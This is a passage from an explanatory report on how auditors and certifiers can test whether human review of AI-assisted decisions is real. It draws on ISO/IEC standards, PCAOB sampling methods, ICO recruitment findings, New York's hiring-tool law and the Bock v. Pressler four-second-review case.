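- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
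- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

Every member of the team must know the client's sector and its relevant practices. The list does not require a background in psychology or in how people work with machines, although automation bias is a psychological problem. Because experienced people are in short supply, the rules also let information security audits count in place of the AI audits that a team leader would otherwise need. This exception lasts until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication.

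ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about independence. The certifier may not advise its client on AI management, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own work, but it still has a commercial interest in keeping the client.

Anyone relying on a certificate should first read its scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system, and if it is part of a larger body, the system covers only the part within those boundaries. The benefits office could certify the department that buys and maintains its software and leave out the caseworkers. A certificate held by the supplier would cover the supplier's own management but not anyone's review of claims. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability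 it is based on, so a reader can ask for that document and see which controls the organisation left out.

The certifier may also have seen less than its client's customers assume. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold any records as confidential, including records about how well controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A benefits office has good reasons to restrict files that contain medical letters, so a certifier might accept a description of the review process and some log entries instead. It could then issue a certificate even though none of its auditors had read a claim file.

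The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The benefits office therefore could not describe its claims decisions as certified, and its supplier could not put the mark on the scoring tool.

### How an office with nominal review could pass

Suppose the benefits office applies for a certificate in a year when its caseworkers approve everything without reading it. Stage 1 still goes well. The office's risk assessment identifies wrongful refusals as a serious risk and names caseworker review as the main control. Every caseworker has attended the course. The procedure tells them to open the original documents before they refuse a claim, and the statement of applicability includes all 38 controls.

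In stage 2, two auditors interview a caseworker, who describes the procedure correctly. They then watch the same caseworker handle a claim, and the caseworker reads the whole file while being observed. Next, they take 30 claims from the log and find a recommendation, a decision, a name and a timestamp for each one. Checking 3,000 claims would make no difference, because a claim that nobody read has the same four entries. The minutes of the management review record that a human approved 100% of decisions, as planned. The office receives its certificate even though its caseworkers approve all 500 of the tool's wrong recommendations.

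A more careful audit team might have stopped this by asking how the office evaluates its main control and refusing to accept a count of approvals as an answer. It could also have compared the number of claims with the caseworkers' hours. The standard allows both steps, and some certifiers surely take them. But someone who sees only the certificate can't tell a thorough audit from a shallow one. The audit report is more informative, particularly if it lists which records the auditors examined and what faults they found.

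The example shows that an office can be certified even if its human review is nominal. Because the office is invented, the example isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Splitting the work between organisations creates another gap. Suppose the supplier of the language model is certified too. The supplier warns in its manual that summaries can omit documents and tells users to check the originals. The benefits office, in its risk assessment, lists the accuracy of summaries as the supplier's responsibility. Each organisation has documented the risk and assigned it to the other, so nobody looks for the missing doctor's letter. The control on allocating responsibilities should prevent this, but an auditor has to compare the two documents to see the conflict, and a certification audit normally covers one organisation at a time.

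A clean record also deserves some suspicion. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to find and correct faults, so a certified office can have many failures on file. If internal auditors reported in April that caseworkers had stopped opening documents during the March backlog, and managers responded by adding staff, that would be better evidence of a working system than three years of reports with no findings.

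### Standards and guidance on oversight itself

Standards bodies are now writing documents specifically about human oversight. The international document is ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation and throughout a system's life. A 12-week ballot among national standards bodies opened on 24 November 2025, and the German public enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. The German standards body, DIN, still lists ISO/IEC 42105 only as a draft. The final version will give guidance rather than set requirements, so a certifier won't be able to certify the benefits office against it.

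The European draft, prEN 18229-3, may matter more because it is meant to support the AI Act's article on human oversight. It is the third part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026. The enquiry on that edition closed on 7 October, and the standard is still a draft. Older documents refer to it under other names. In March 2026 its title still included transparency, and a Spanish guide from December 2025 places human oversight in the framework's first part, which now covers only logging.

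The European draft addresses several ways human review can become a formality. DIN's contents list has separate headings for overload, the time available to react, awareness of automation bias, and testing for automation bias. The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also has a section on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent in biometric identification, where the law can require two people to confirm a match.

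Testing for automation bias would be better than just telling staff that it exists. However, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the scoring tool's supplier would probably do most of the testing, perhaps with volunteers in a quiet room. A good result would support the design of the screen, but it would be weak evidence of how well the benefits office's own caseworkers resist automation bias during a backlog.

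ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to have a process for assessing how their AI systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to do these assessments, when to repeat them and what to record. A thorough assessment by a benefits office would state that caseworkers might misuse its tool by approving decisions without reading them. It would also record that someone could lose their home because of a wrongful refusal, and that the office relies on caseworkers to prevent this. An auditor can later hold the office to those statements, but has nothing specific to test if the assessment only lists "human in the loop" as a safeguard.

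The most detailed official advice on the AI Act's oversight article comes from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). Its guide isn't legally binding, and the agency plans to revise it as the law and the standards change. In one of its two running examples, which is close to the benefits office, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official has to validate the amount using the family's economic and social information. The agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision.

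The guide goes beyond paperwork in one respect, by suggesting that suppliers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this, mark it as an error and enter the right range. The organisation using the system then analyses the responses to judge how well its staff can supervise it. AESIA would keep this mode out of live work, because a deliberate error there could lead to a wrong decision in a real case.

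But AESIA's documentation list has 32 items, and 24 of them are requirements documents and manuals on subjects such as data, logs and cybersecurity. Only one item concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function. None of the 32 is a record of how the reviewers performed. An office could have every document on the list and a tool with the test mode without ever having used that mode.

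### Checklists or tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), discusses the gap between having a safeguard and knowing that it works. It describes a range of possible methods, from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer is adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with a system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect its errors, intervene when they should and override it correctly.

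Checklists are inexpensive and familiar to auditors. Langer and colleagues object that checklists risk certifying oversight that doesn't work, since a reviewer could satisfy every item and still catch nothing. Making the list longer doesn't solve this. Auditors could always add more detailed requirements, such as for the reviewer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and there is no obvious rule for deciding when the list is complete or how often to go through it again.

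Tests measure whether oversight works, but they need people who know how to design and interpret studies. A result from one setting may not apply to another. Monitoring a self-driving car takes sustained attention, whereas reviewing job applications may take training in ethical reasoning. Results can also become outdated when staff or software change. Some failures are hard to score. A test can include a benefit claim with a known right answer, but people disagree about what a fair set of decisions would look like, and the various definitions of fairness can't all be met at once.

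The reviews would add little work for an office of this size. If caseworkers reviewed 200 test claims at 20 minutes each, they would spend about 67 hours, or 2% of the 3,300 hours needed to read the year's claims properly. Specialists would need further time to prepare the claims and analyse the results, and the office would have to repeat the exercise after major changes. For a small company that makes a few dozen AI-assisted decisions a year, the preparation could take more work than the reviews. Langer and colleagues also worry that if nobody knows what counts as compliance, small companies without a legal department may avoid using AI altogether.

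They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This rule would miss the worst cases. The benefits office with nominal review would pass without a test because every item on the checklist has a clear answer: the training took place, the override button works and the procedure is in force. It would be better to decide which offices to test by how much harm a missed error could do, or by a random draw that no office could predict.

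More frequent audits are another common proposal. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties, with periodic re-auditing. An independent auditor has less reason to overlook a weak answer, and a return visit may reveal that staff have abandoned a procedure. Both benefits depend on what the auditor examines. Repeating the same checklist every year would produce more certificates for the benefits office but no information about its caseworkers' reading.

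Paperwork is still useful because tests of oversight depend on it. Without a written procedure, an auditor who finds that caseworkers never open the original documents can't show that they were supposed to. If no one was assigned to check the AI summary, the supervisor can say it was the caseworker's job, and the caseworker can blame the supplier. And unless the organization decides in advance to log both the AI recommendation and the outcome, there may be no records to test a year later.

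Dated documents also limit a danger identified by Langer and colleagues, that an organisation explaining itself after the event can justify almost any arrangement as the best one possible. An office that wrote in January that caseworkers would spend about 20 minutes on each claim will find it harder to argue in December that two minutes was always enough. This is a strong argument for using documents to prepare for a test, but it does not justify accepting them in place of one.

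### What paper evidence can settle

Documents can show that review is nominal more reliably than they can show that it is real. If the system's access settings don't let caseworkers change a recommendation, they lack authority, even if the AI policy grants it. If the staffing plan provides too few hours for the reading that the procedure requires, caseworkers can't read most claims as required. In both cases the auditor can conclude from the documents alone that the design is faulty. If the permissions and hours are sufficient, the documents still don't show whether anyone used them.

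Comparing documents often reveals more than reading any one of them closely. The version history might show that the office wrote its review procedure the week before the certifier's visit. A supplier's release notes may describe a scoring method introduced in June, while the office's training slides still explain the old one. The minutes of management reviews record which figures managers asked for. If nobody asked how many errors the caseworkers caught, managers had little basis for calling the caseworkers' review effective.

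Policy documents can also show who was responsible for what on a given date, which matters when a decision has passed through a supplier, a caseworker and a supervisor. They can't show that anyone considered a particular claim, because the office wrote them before the claim arrived. The auditor has to check the case files for that. If the procedure in force in March required caseworkers to open the original documents and record a reason specific to the claimant, the auditor knows what to look for in each file from that month.

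## What auditors learn from testing a sample of reviews

To find out whether caseworkers followed the review procedure, an auditor has to open decided claims and look for signs of it. Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. Companies rely on managers to check figures for mistakes and sign that they have done so, and the auditor has to establish whether anyone looked. Financial auditing methods suit AI-assisted decisions fairly well, although accountants developed them for monthly totals rather than decisions about individual people.

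### How financial auditors test a manager's review

US public companies must assess every year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work, and larger ones need an independent auditor to attest to the result. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, found that many of them tested managers' reviews too lightly. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how to test these reviews properly. According to the alert, checking that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

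In one worked example, a company has four branches. Every month, each branch's controller, who runs its accounts, compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with last year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, and the two discuss the results.

The auditor first tests the review's design effectiveness. The table applies the PCAOB staff's considerations to the branch and to a caseworker's review in the benefits office.

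| Consideration | Branch controller's review | Caseworker's review |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To catch misstated expenses, which takes more than explaining differences | To catch wrong recommendations, which takes more than recording a human approval |
| Precision | Compares figures branch by branch, not for the whole company | Examines each claim, not monthly refusal totals |
| Criteria for investigation | The size of difference that the controller must look into | What the caseworker must do when a document conflicts with the score or summary |
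| Competence and authority | Knows the accounts and can get them corrected | Knows the benefit rules and can change the outcome |
| Frequency | Often enough to catch errors before they affect the accounts | Every claim, before the letter goes out |
| Information used | Complete and accurate forecasts and system reports | The original documents, or a summary that leaves nothing important out |

The criteria for investigation are easy to overlook. A controller who investigates only very large differences will miss smaller errors that add up. If the benefits office tells caseworkers to open the original documents only when the tool reports low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. An auditor can find this fault in the instructions without examining any claims.

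The auditor then tests whether the review operated as designed. For a selection of months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, follows what the controller did about each significant difference, and repeats the analysis to see whether it identifies the same differences. The auditor also attends some of the controller's meetings with the chief financial officer, or reads summaries of them, and checks whether anyone corrected the problems. Most of this work concerns the exceptions, because even a diligent controller has little to do in a month when every figure matches the forecast.

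The PCAOB staff also warn auditors against inferring that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. That inference would be even less reliable in the benefits office, where most decisions are correct even if nobody reads the claims.

These tests are still current. The alert gives staff views and isn't binding, but the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page still lists it. The binding standard, now the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, requires auditors to test both design and operation, and the small amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 don't change those requirements.

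Auditors don't always apply a good method well. When PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by eight firms in 2010, they found that in 46 of them (15%) the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. That figure covers all kinds of controls, but inspectors frequently cited poor testing of managers' reviews.

### Testing a caseworker's review

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they normally produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works.

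Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the final record, using the same documents and software as the staff. A walkthrough can cover the whole decision chain for a claim, but one that covers only the caseworker's step is also useful. The auditor sits at the caseworker's screen and notes what appears first, how many clicks it takes to reach the doctor's letter, and what happens when the caseworker tries to override the recommendation.

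The auditor can interview the caseworker at the same desk, and might ask when a document last contradicted the summary and what the caseworker did about it, rather than asking them to recite the procedure. The tool makes 500 wrong recommendations a year, so the auditor should look more closely at a caseworker who can't remember any of them.

Before inspecting the files, the auditor has to decide what counts as a failure. In the benefits office, a review of a refused claim could fail if the caseworker didn't open the original documents before deciding, or didn't record a reason specific to the claimant. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor should ordinarily count a selected item as a failure if its evidence is missing and there is no other way to test it. Under the same standard, the auditor should treat two controls as one if both are needed to deal with a risk, so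 the review of a claim fails if either the caseworker or the supervisor skipped their part.

The standard also states that sampling generally doesn't work for controls that leave no documentary evidence. If the office's log holds only a recommendation, a decision, a name and a timestamp, checking more files won't help. The auditor can still report as a finding that the office can't show its review is real.

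In re-performance, another qualified person decides the claim again. An accountant who re-performs a controller's analysis normally uses the same information as the controller. For an AI-assisted decision, however, the second reviewer should work from the original documents without seeing the score, the generated summary or the caseworker's decision, since any of these could bias their judgment. The auditor then compares the tool's recommendation with the caseworker's and second reviewer's decisions.

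Agreement between the caseworker and the second reviewer is weak evidence that the caseworker reviewed a claim carefully. Suppose the auditor has 59 claims decided again, and the second reviewer gets every one right. If the caseworkers had approved all 59 recommendations without reading anything, about 56 of their decisions would still match. The auditor learns most from the three or so claims on which the second reviewer disagrees with the tool's recommendation. For these, the auditor can check whether the caseworker noticed the problem, what they did about it, and whether the supervisor let the correction stand. A third person should also look at these claims, because the second reviewer may be mistaken and some benefit rules leave room for judgement.

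Three claims are too few to estimate a detection rate, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch. The auditor would need to read about 1,180 randomly sampled claims to find 59 wrong recommendations, which would take 393 hours at 20 minutes per claim. Planting errors is a way to measure detection in less time.

The auditor must also test the information that the reviewer relied on. PCAOB inspectors found firms that had tested a manager's review but not the system report the manager used, or not the query that extracted the data for the report. In the benefits office, the auditor should compare the generated summary with the full file for each sampled claim. Otherwise the auditor could pass a careful review that was based on an incomplete summary.

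Companies complain that this kind of testing produces too much paperwork. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports on 32 interviews about eight public companies, 24 with the companies' accounting staff and eight with their auditors. The accounting staff said that detailed notes about a judgement led the auditor to ask more questions, which required more notes. Companies have an interest in cheaper audits, and the two bodies that supported the study are linked to audit firms and to finance executives. The complaint is still plausible, because the record of a judgement has no natural end point.

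In the benefits office, five extra minutes of note-taking per claim would add about 830 hours of work a year, a quarter of the time that caseworkers need for reading. It would be better to have the software record which documents they opened and ask them for one specific reason. Neither that record nor a page of notes would prove that a caseworker thought about the claim.

### How many files to read

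If a share *p* of all reviews failed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. So if caseworkers had failed to review 5% or more of the claims, auditors would draw a clean sample of 59 less than one time in 20. They express this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 files the chance is 0.051, slightly too high for 95% confidence. AS 2315 uses the round number 60 in its example.

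The sample size an auditor needs does not depend on the total number of claims, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 59 supports the same conclusion about 10,000 claims as about a million. To support a stricter limit, such as a failure rate below 1%, the auditor would have to find no failures in 299 files.

A single failure changes the result a lot. The table uses figures from the audit sampling guide of the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, as reproduced in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. The last column applies those figures to the benefits office.

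| Files in the sample | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Claims this could mean, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.6% | 960 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 770 |
| 60 | 2 | 10.2% | 1,020 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | 470 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |

The certification auditors who took 30 claims from the log therefore could not have ruled out 900 unread claims, even if the log could have revealed an unread claim. An auditor who finds one failure in 60 files also can't pull 40 more and use the row for 100, because the figures are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who expects an occasional failure should plan to test 100 files from the start.

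Auditors have to judge whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable, because the answer doesn't follow from the arithmetic. AS 2315 gives 5% or less as a reasonable tolerance when an auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when the auditor also has other evidence. Those figures are for company accounts, where an invoice that nobody approved may still be correct. An unread benefit claim may also have the right outcome, but the ICO's draft guidance requires human involvement in every decision. A clean sample of 60 supports the claim that caseworkers usually reviewed the files, but 490 people could still have had decisions that were solely automated.

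The result also depends on which claims could have been drawn. If the auditor draws 59 claims at random from the whole year, about five will come from March, when the caseworkers stopped reading, and the chance of drawing none from that month is only 0.6%. If the auditor draws all 59 in February, the sample will include no claims from March. Shorter lapses are harder to catch, and a sample of 59 from the whole year would miss a one-week lapse about one time in three.

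PCAOB inspectors found audit teams that had tested difficult controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, which would help if an office tidies its files before each annual audit.

The list the auditor samples from can also be incomplete. AS 2315 gives the example of a company that leaves purchases out of its accounts. An auditor will never find those purchases by sampling the recorded ones. In the benefits office, a sample from the log of completed reviews would miss claims still waiting in the fraud queue and any that the software closed without sending to a caseworker. The auditor should sample from the list of claims received instead.

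### Why rejected people need a separate sample

Reviewers may give some people careful attention and others almost none. The ICO saw this in its talks with over 30 employers, described in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment report. Most employers required hiring managers to look at candidates' suitability scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers weighed up the high scorers but rubber-stamped the result for low scorers or did not step in at all.

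In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. Both the training record and the file of a successful candidate would look fine to an auditor.

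The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Suppose the managers at such a company carefully read the 500 highest-scoring applications and reject the other 9,500 with a click. An auditor who sampled 59 of the 100 people hired would find no failures, although 95% of the applicants never received a real review.

The ICO examined employers' processes but not what happened to candidates, so its evidence can show that this uneven review exists, but not how many people missed out on a job because of it. It has since written to the employers that were probably making solely automated decisions and set them a date for improvements. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, 16 have confirmed that they will act on its recommendations, but it would take a later test to show whether their managers now read the low scorers' answers.

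In the benefits office, the equivalent of a low-scoring candidate is a claim that the tool rates high risk. Suppose the caseworkers refuse the 200 riskiest claims each year without reading them and review all the others properly, so that the overall failure rate is 2%. A random sample of 59 claims would contain about one of the unread claims on average, but 30% of the time it would contain none. In that case, the auditor would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This would be true, but it wouldn't show that nobody read the 200 claims most likely to end in a wrongful accusation or a lost home.

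The auditor can fix this by drawing separate samples of 59 from the claims the office paid, those it refused, and those the tool rated riskiest, counting each claim in only one group. The three samples total 177 files and take about 59 hours to read. The auditor may not need to read them all, because showing that a control has failed takes less evidence than showing that it works. If reviewers hadn't read any of the first ten files from the riskiest group, checking the other 49 would add little.

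PCAOB inspectors found financial audit firms that had made the same mistake, testing controls at some of a company's locations and applying the results to the rest without checking that the controls were the same everywhere. An auditor of human review should expect differences wherever reviewers have a reason to hurry, and may also need separate samples for a short-staffed team or for files in a language that few caseworkers read.

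### What the ICO expects organisations to record

A sample of reviews is only as useful to auditors as the records behind it. In *Human review*, a page of its AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI system, with the reasons. It also expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload and enough time. Reviewers should be independent and able to influence decisions at senior level, and their job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect this.

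The override log is the easiest of these to sample, but it is also easy to misread because it leaves out the claims on which the caseworker agreed with the tool. The log will be empty if caseworkers approve every claim without reading it, and also if the tool never makes a mistake. The toolkit partly fills this gap by also asking organisations to log what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. An auditor should take most of the sample from the claims on which the caseworker agreed with the tool, since that is where nominal reviews will be.

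The ICO doesn't say how many cases make a manageable load. The auditor has to work this out for each job, for instance by timing how long it takes to read some of the sampled files properly and multiplying the time per file by the number of claims each caseworker has to clear.

Sampled files are a better test of caseworkers' independence than job descriptions and reporting lines, because they show what happened after a caseworker disagreed with the tool. If the supervisor restored the tool's recommendation in eight of ten overrides and gave no reason, the caseworkers had little influence. The people who check the reviews also need independence. PCAOB staff consider testers less objective if they report to whoever is responsible for the control, so an auditor should be wary of quality checks by someone who reports to the head of claims.

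An organisation that uses reviewers from an outside firm should check that they review at the right stage and as directed. Providers and deployers should also keep their review processes separate, so the benefits office could not count the supplier's own quality checks as a substitute for its caseworkers' reading.

In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a written test plan for having people check the AI system's outputs. The plan should give the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The ICO does not set an equivalent plan for checking the reviewers, though it lists "mystery shopping", a form of planted test, as an option. An office could use the same format for both plans.

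### What published audits have tested

Regulators and audit offices have begun to examine organisations that use AI in decisions about people, but they often do not test the human reviewers. The ICO audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, before its talks with employers, and reported the results in November 2024. Many providers monitored the accuracy and bias of their tools, while some did not test accuracy, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*. Many had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions without a human. The later talks suggested that employers were using them that way, which auditing only the providers would not have revealed.

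New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, to publish a summary and to notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

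The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches, some of which may turn out to be harmless. This re-performance of the regulator's own reviews revealed a discrepancy that a count of completed reviews would not have shown. The Comptroller also found that the first reviews were weak because the agency's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

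The auditors also tested the complaints process by calling the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the agency. A regulator that relies on complaints could easily have taken the resulting lack of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

The Comptroller's comparison could not show whether recruiters had considered any candidates. The published bias audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. Someone who rereads one can notice that a required figure is missing, but can't tell whether the employer supplied accurate data or whether a manager opened a rejected application. The agency has agreed to add interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would make its reviews more like walkthroughs.

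The 32 published audits also leave out employers that decided the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that wrongly believes its managers weigh the whole application, as many employers in the ICO's talks seem to have believed, would have no reason to publish an audit.

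A 2026 follow-up audit by the state Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A longer list gives auditors more tools to sample from, but they still can't sample decisions made with a tool that no agency reported.

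## What time and workload records show

The benefits office's software logs cover all 10,000 claims, but in much less detail than an auditor would get from a sample of 59 files. The auditor can combine the logs with staffing records to find reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the file.

### Turning a log into evidence

Case-handling software typically records when someone opens a file and when they enter a decision. It may also record which documents they displayed, and whether they approved claims one at a time or in a batch. Suppose a caseworker opens a claim with a forty-page file at 10:02:10 and confirms a refusal at 10:02:31. If they had never opened the claim before, they can't have read the file in those 21 seconds.

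A list of the documents a caseworker opened is often better evidence than the time spent on the file, because it doesn't depend on how fast people read. If a doctor's letter never appeared on the caseworker's screen, the caseworker didn't read it there, however long the file was open.

| Record | What the auditor can work out | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| File opened, decision entered | The longest time the caseworker could have spent on the claim in that session | An earlier session or a paper copy |
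| Documents displayed | Whether the doctor's letter reached the screen | A letter that the caseworker opened but didn't read |
| Batch approvals | How many claims one click decided | Claims that the caseworker read individually beforehand |
| Decisions per person per day | The highest possible average time per claim | Other duties, which make the true average lower |
| Rotas, leave and job descriptions | The hours available for review | Overtime, or staff lent to another team |

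The auditor also needs to know what the software measures, and can check by timing a test claim with a stopwatch and comparing the result with the log. Some systems record only the minute, so a review that starts and ends at 8:22 could have lasted anywhere from one second to 59. Others might count the time until the user opens the next file, which could include a lunch break.

### Four seconds in *Bock v. Pressler*

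Judge Kevin McNulty relied on this kind of log in his 2014 opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, a US federal case. Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, was trying to collect about $8,000 in credit card debt from Bock for Midland Funding, which had bought the debt. In October 2011, one of the firm's lawyers signed a court complaint against Bock. Bock settled for $3,000 but sued the firm, arguing that the signature was misleading because no lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the complaint. US law prohibits false or misleading statements in debt collection, including falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer.

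Software and staff who were not lawyers did almost all the preparation:

1. Midland sent the firm basic data, such as Bock's name, address and balance, and a new claims department checked that nothing was missing.
2. An outside vendor's software looked for deaths, bankruptcies, bad addresses and duplicate claims. The firm's own software then ran similar checks.
3. The firm sent a form letter. After 35 days without payment, a second department checked the data again and confirmed that the debt was not too old to sue over.
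4. A third team repeated some of these checks, filled in a standard complaint and put it in a queue for the lawyer.

The lawyer had two screens, one showing the draft complaint and the other showing a summary of the data and any warnings from earlier checks. If they matched and he saw no problem, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature. He reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds on a day when he reviewed 673 complaints, approving 663 and rejecting 10.

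McNulty held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. The lawyer had done neither, and McNulty wrote that a four-second scan is not reasonable attorney review. He found nothing wrong with the automation.

The evidence before the court also showed that neither the firm's staff nor its software had checked Bock's credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland. Yet the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the account. The case had passed through three teams and two sets of software checks before it reached the lawyer, but these had mostly covered the same basic data. McNulty held that this work could not replace the lawyer's own review.

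He also said the four seconds might have mattered less if the lawyer had learned what those documents contained in some other way. An auditor who finds a 21-second review should therefore look for earlier sessions and ask the caseworker how else they could have known what was in the file.

Even without the four-second record, the daily count would have shown that the average review was short. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so a lawyer who reviews 673 complaints has at most 43 seconds for each on average, even with no breaks or other work. With 1,000 complaints, the maximum average is 29 seconds. An average can't rule out a careful reading of any one complaint, since the lawyer could have spent an hour on Bock's and less on the others. But the log shows that the lawyer spent four seconds on Bock's.

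### How courts have treated short reviews since

Pressler appealed. Two federal regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, supported Bock. They argued that four seconds was not enough "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

The appeals court never ruled on that argument. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in another case that breaking a statute's procedural rules does not always cause such an injury. In Judge Rendell's 2016 opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, the appeals court sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had standing. In his 2017 opinion in the same case, McNulty decided that Bock did and restored the $1,000 judgment.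 He explained that the law entitled Bock to truthful information about whether a lawyer had reviewed the complaint, but not to the review itself.

Courts may never decide whether a review was too short, even when the workload figures look bad, because the person suing may lack standing. In a case described in insideARM's *Sixth Circuit Holds Consumer Lacked Standing*, a man named Buchholz argued that a law firm sent so many collection letters that its lawyers couldn't have reviewed his accounts. He didn't deny that the accounts were his, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case for lack of standing. Orrick (2026) reports that a court dismissed another claim under the same debt collection law, about markings on an envelope, because the plaintiff alleged no concrete injury.

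In 2016 the CFPB found that lawyers at Pressler, a debt collection law firm, generally spent less than a few minutes on each case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. It ordered the firm and two partners to pay $1 million. In an earlier case against another firm, the CFPB alleged that lawyers spent less than a minute reviewing each complaint, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Settles with Law Firm* (2015). The Pressler order required the firm to obtain and review documents about each debt before suing, and to keep an electronic record showing that it followed proper procedures, but set no minimum review time. The two settlements had changed practice among collection lawyers by 2017, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

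The CFPB later proposed a general definition of meaningful involvement, which also set no minimum time. A lawyer would have met it by personally reviewing the court paper and the supporting information and concluding that the facts and law supported the claim. The CFPB dropped the definition in 2020 after consumer advocates called it too lenient and the industry questioned its legal basis, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's final collections rule* (2020) explains.

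Courts considering the quality of a review have not always treated a short time as decisive. In *Katie Diehm v. Messerli & Kramer, P.A.* (2019), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, a lawyer had logged in, signed a complaint for $626.09 and logged out, all at 8:22 a.m. He swore that he had read the account's terms, its statements and the bill of sale. The court accepted that less than a minute could be enough for a short standard form if he had already studied the underlying material, and left the question to a jury.

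The workload evidence in that case was also weaker than in *Bock*. The lawyer had approved 636 cases in a month, or about 29 per working day, which allows up to 17 minutes for each, although he had other duties. The plaintiff also pointed to 261 complaints that the firm filed over the following week and suggested that the lawyer had signed them all on one day. The judge found this inference hard to understand. An auditor could make a similar mistake by treating the date the benefits office posted its letters as the date caseworkers reviewed the claims.

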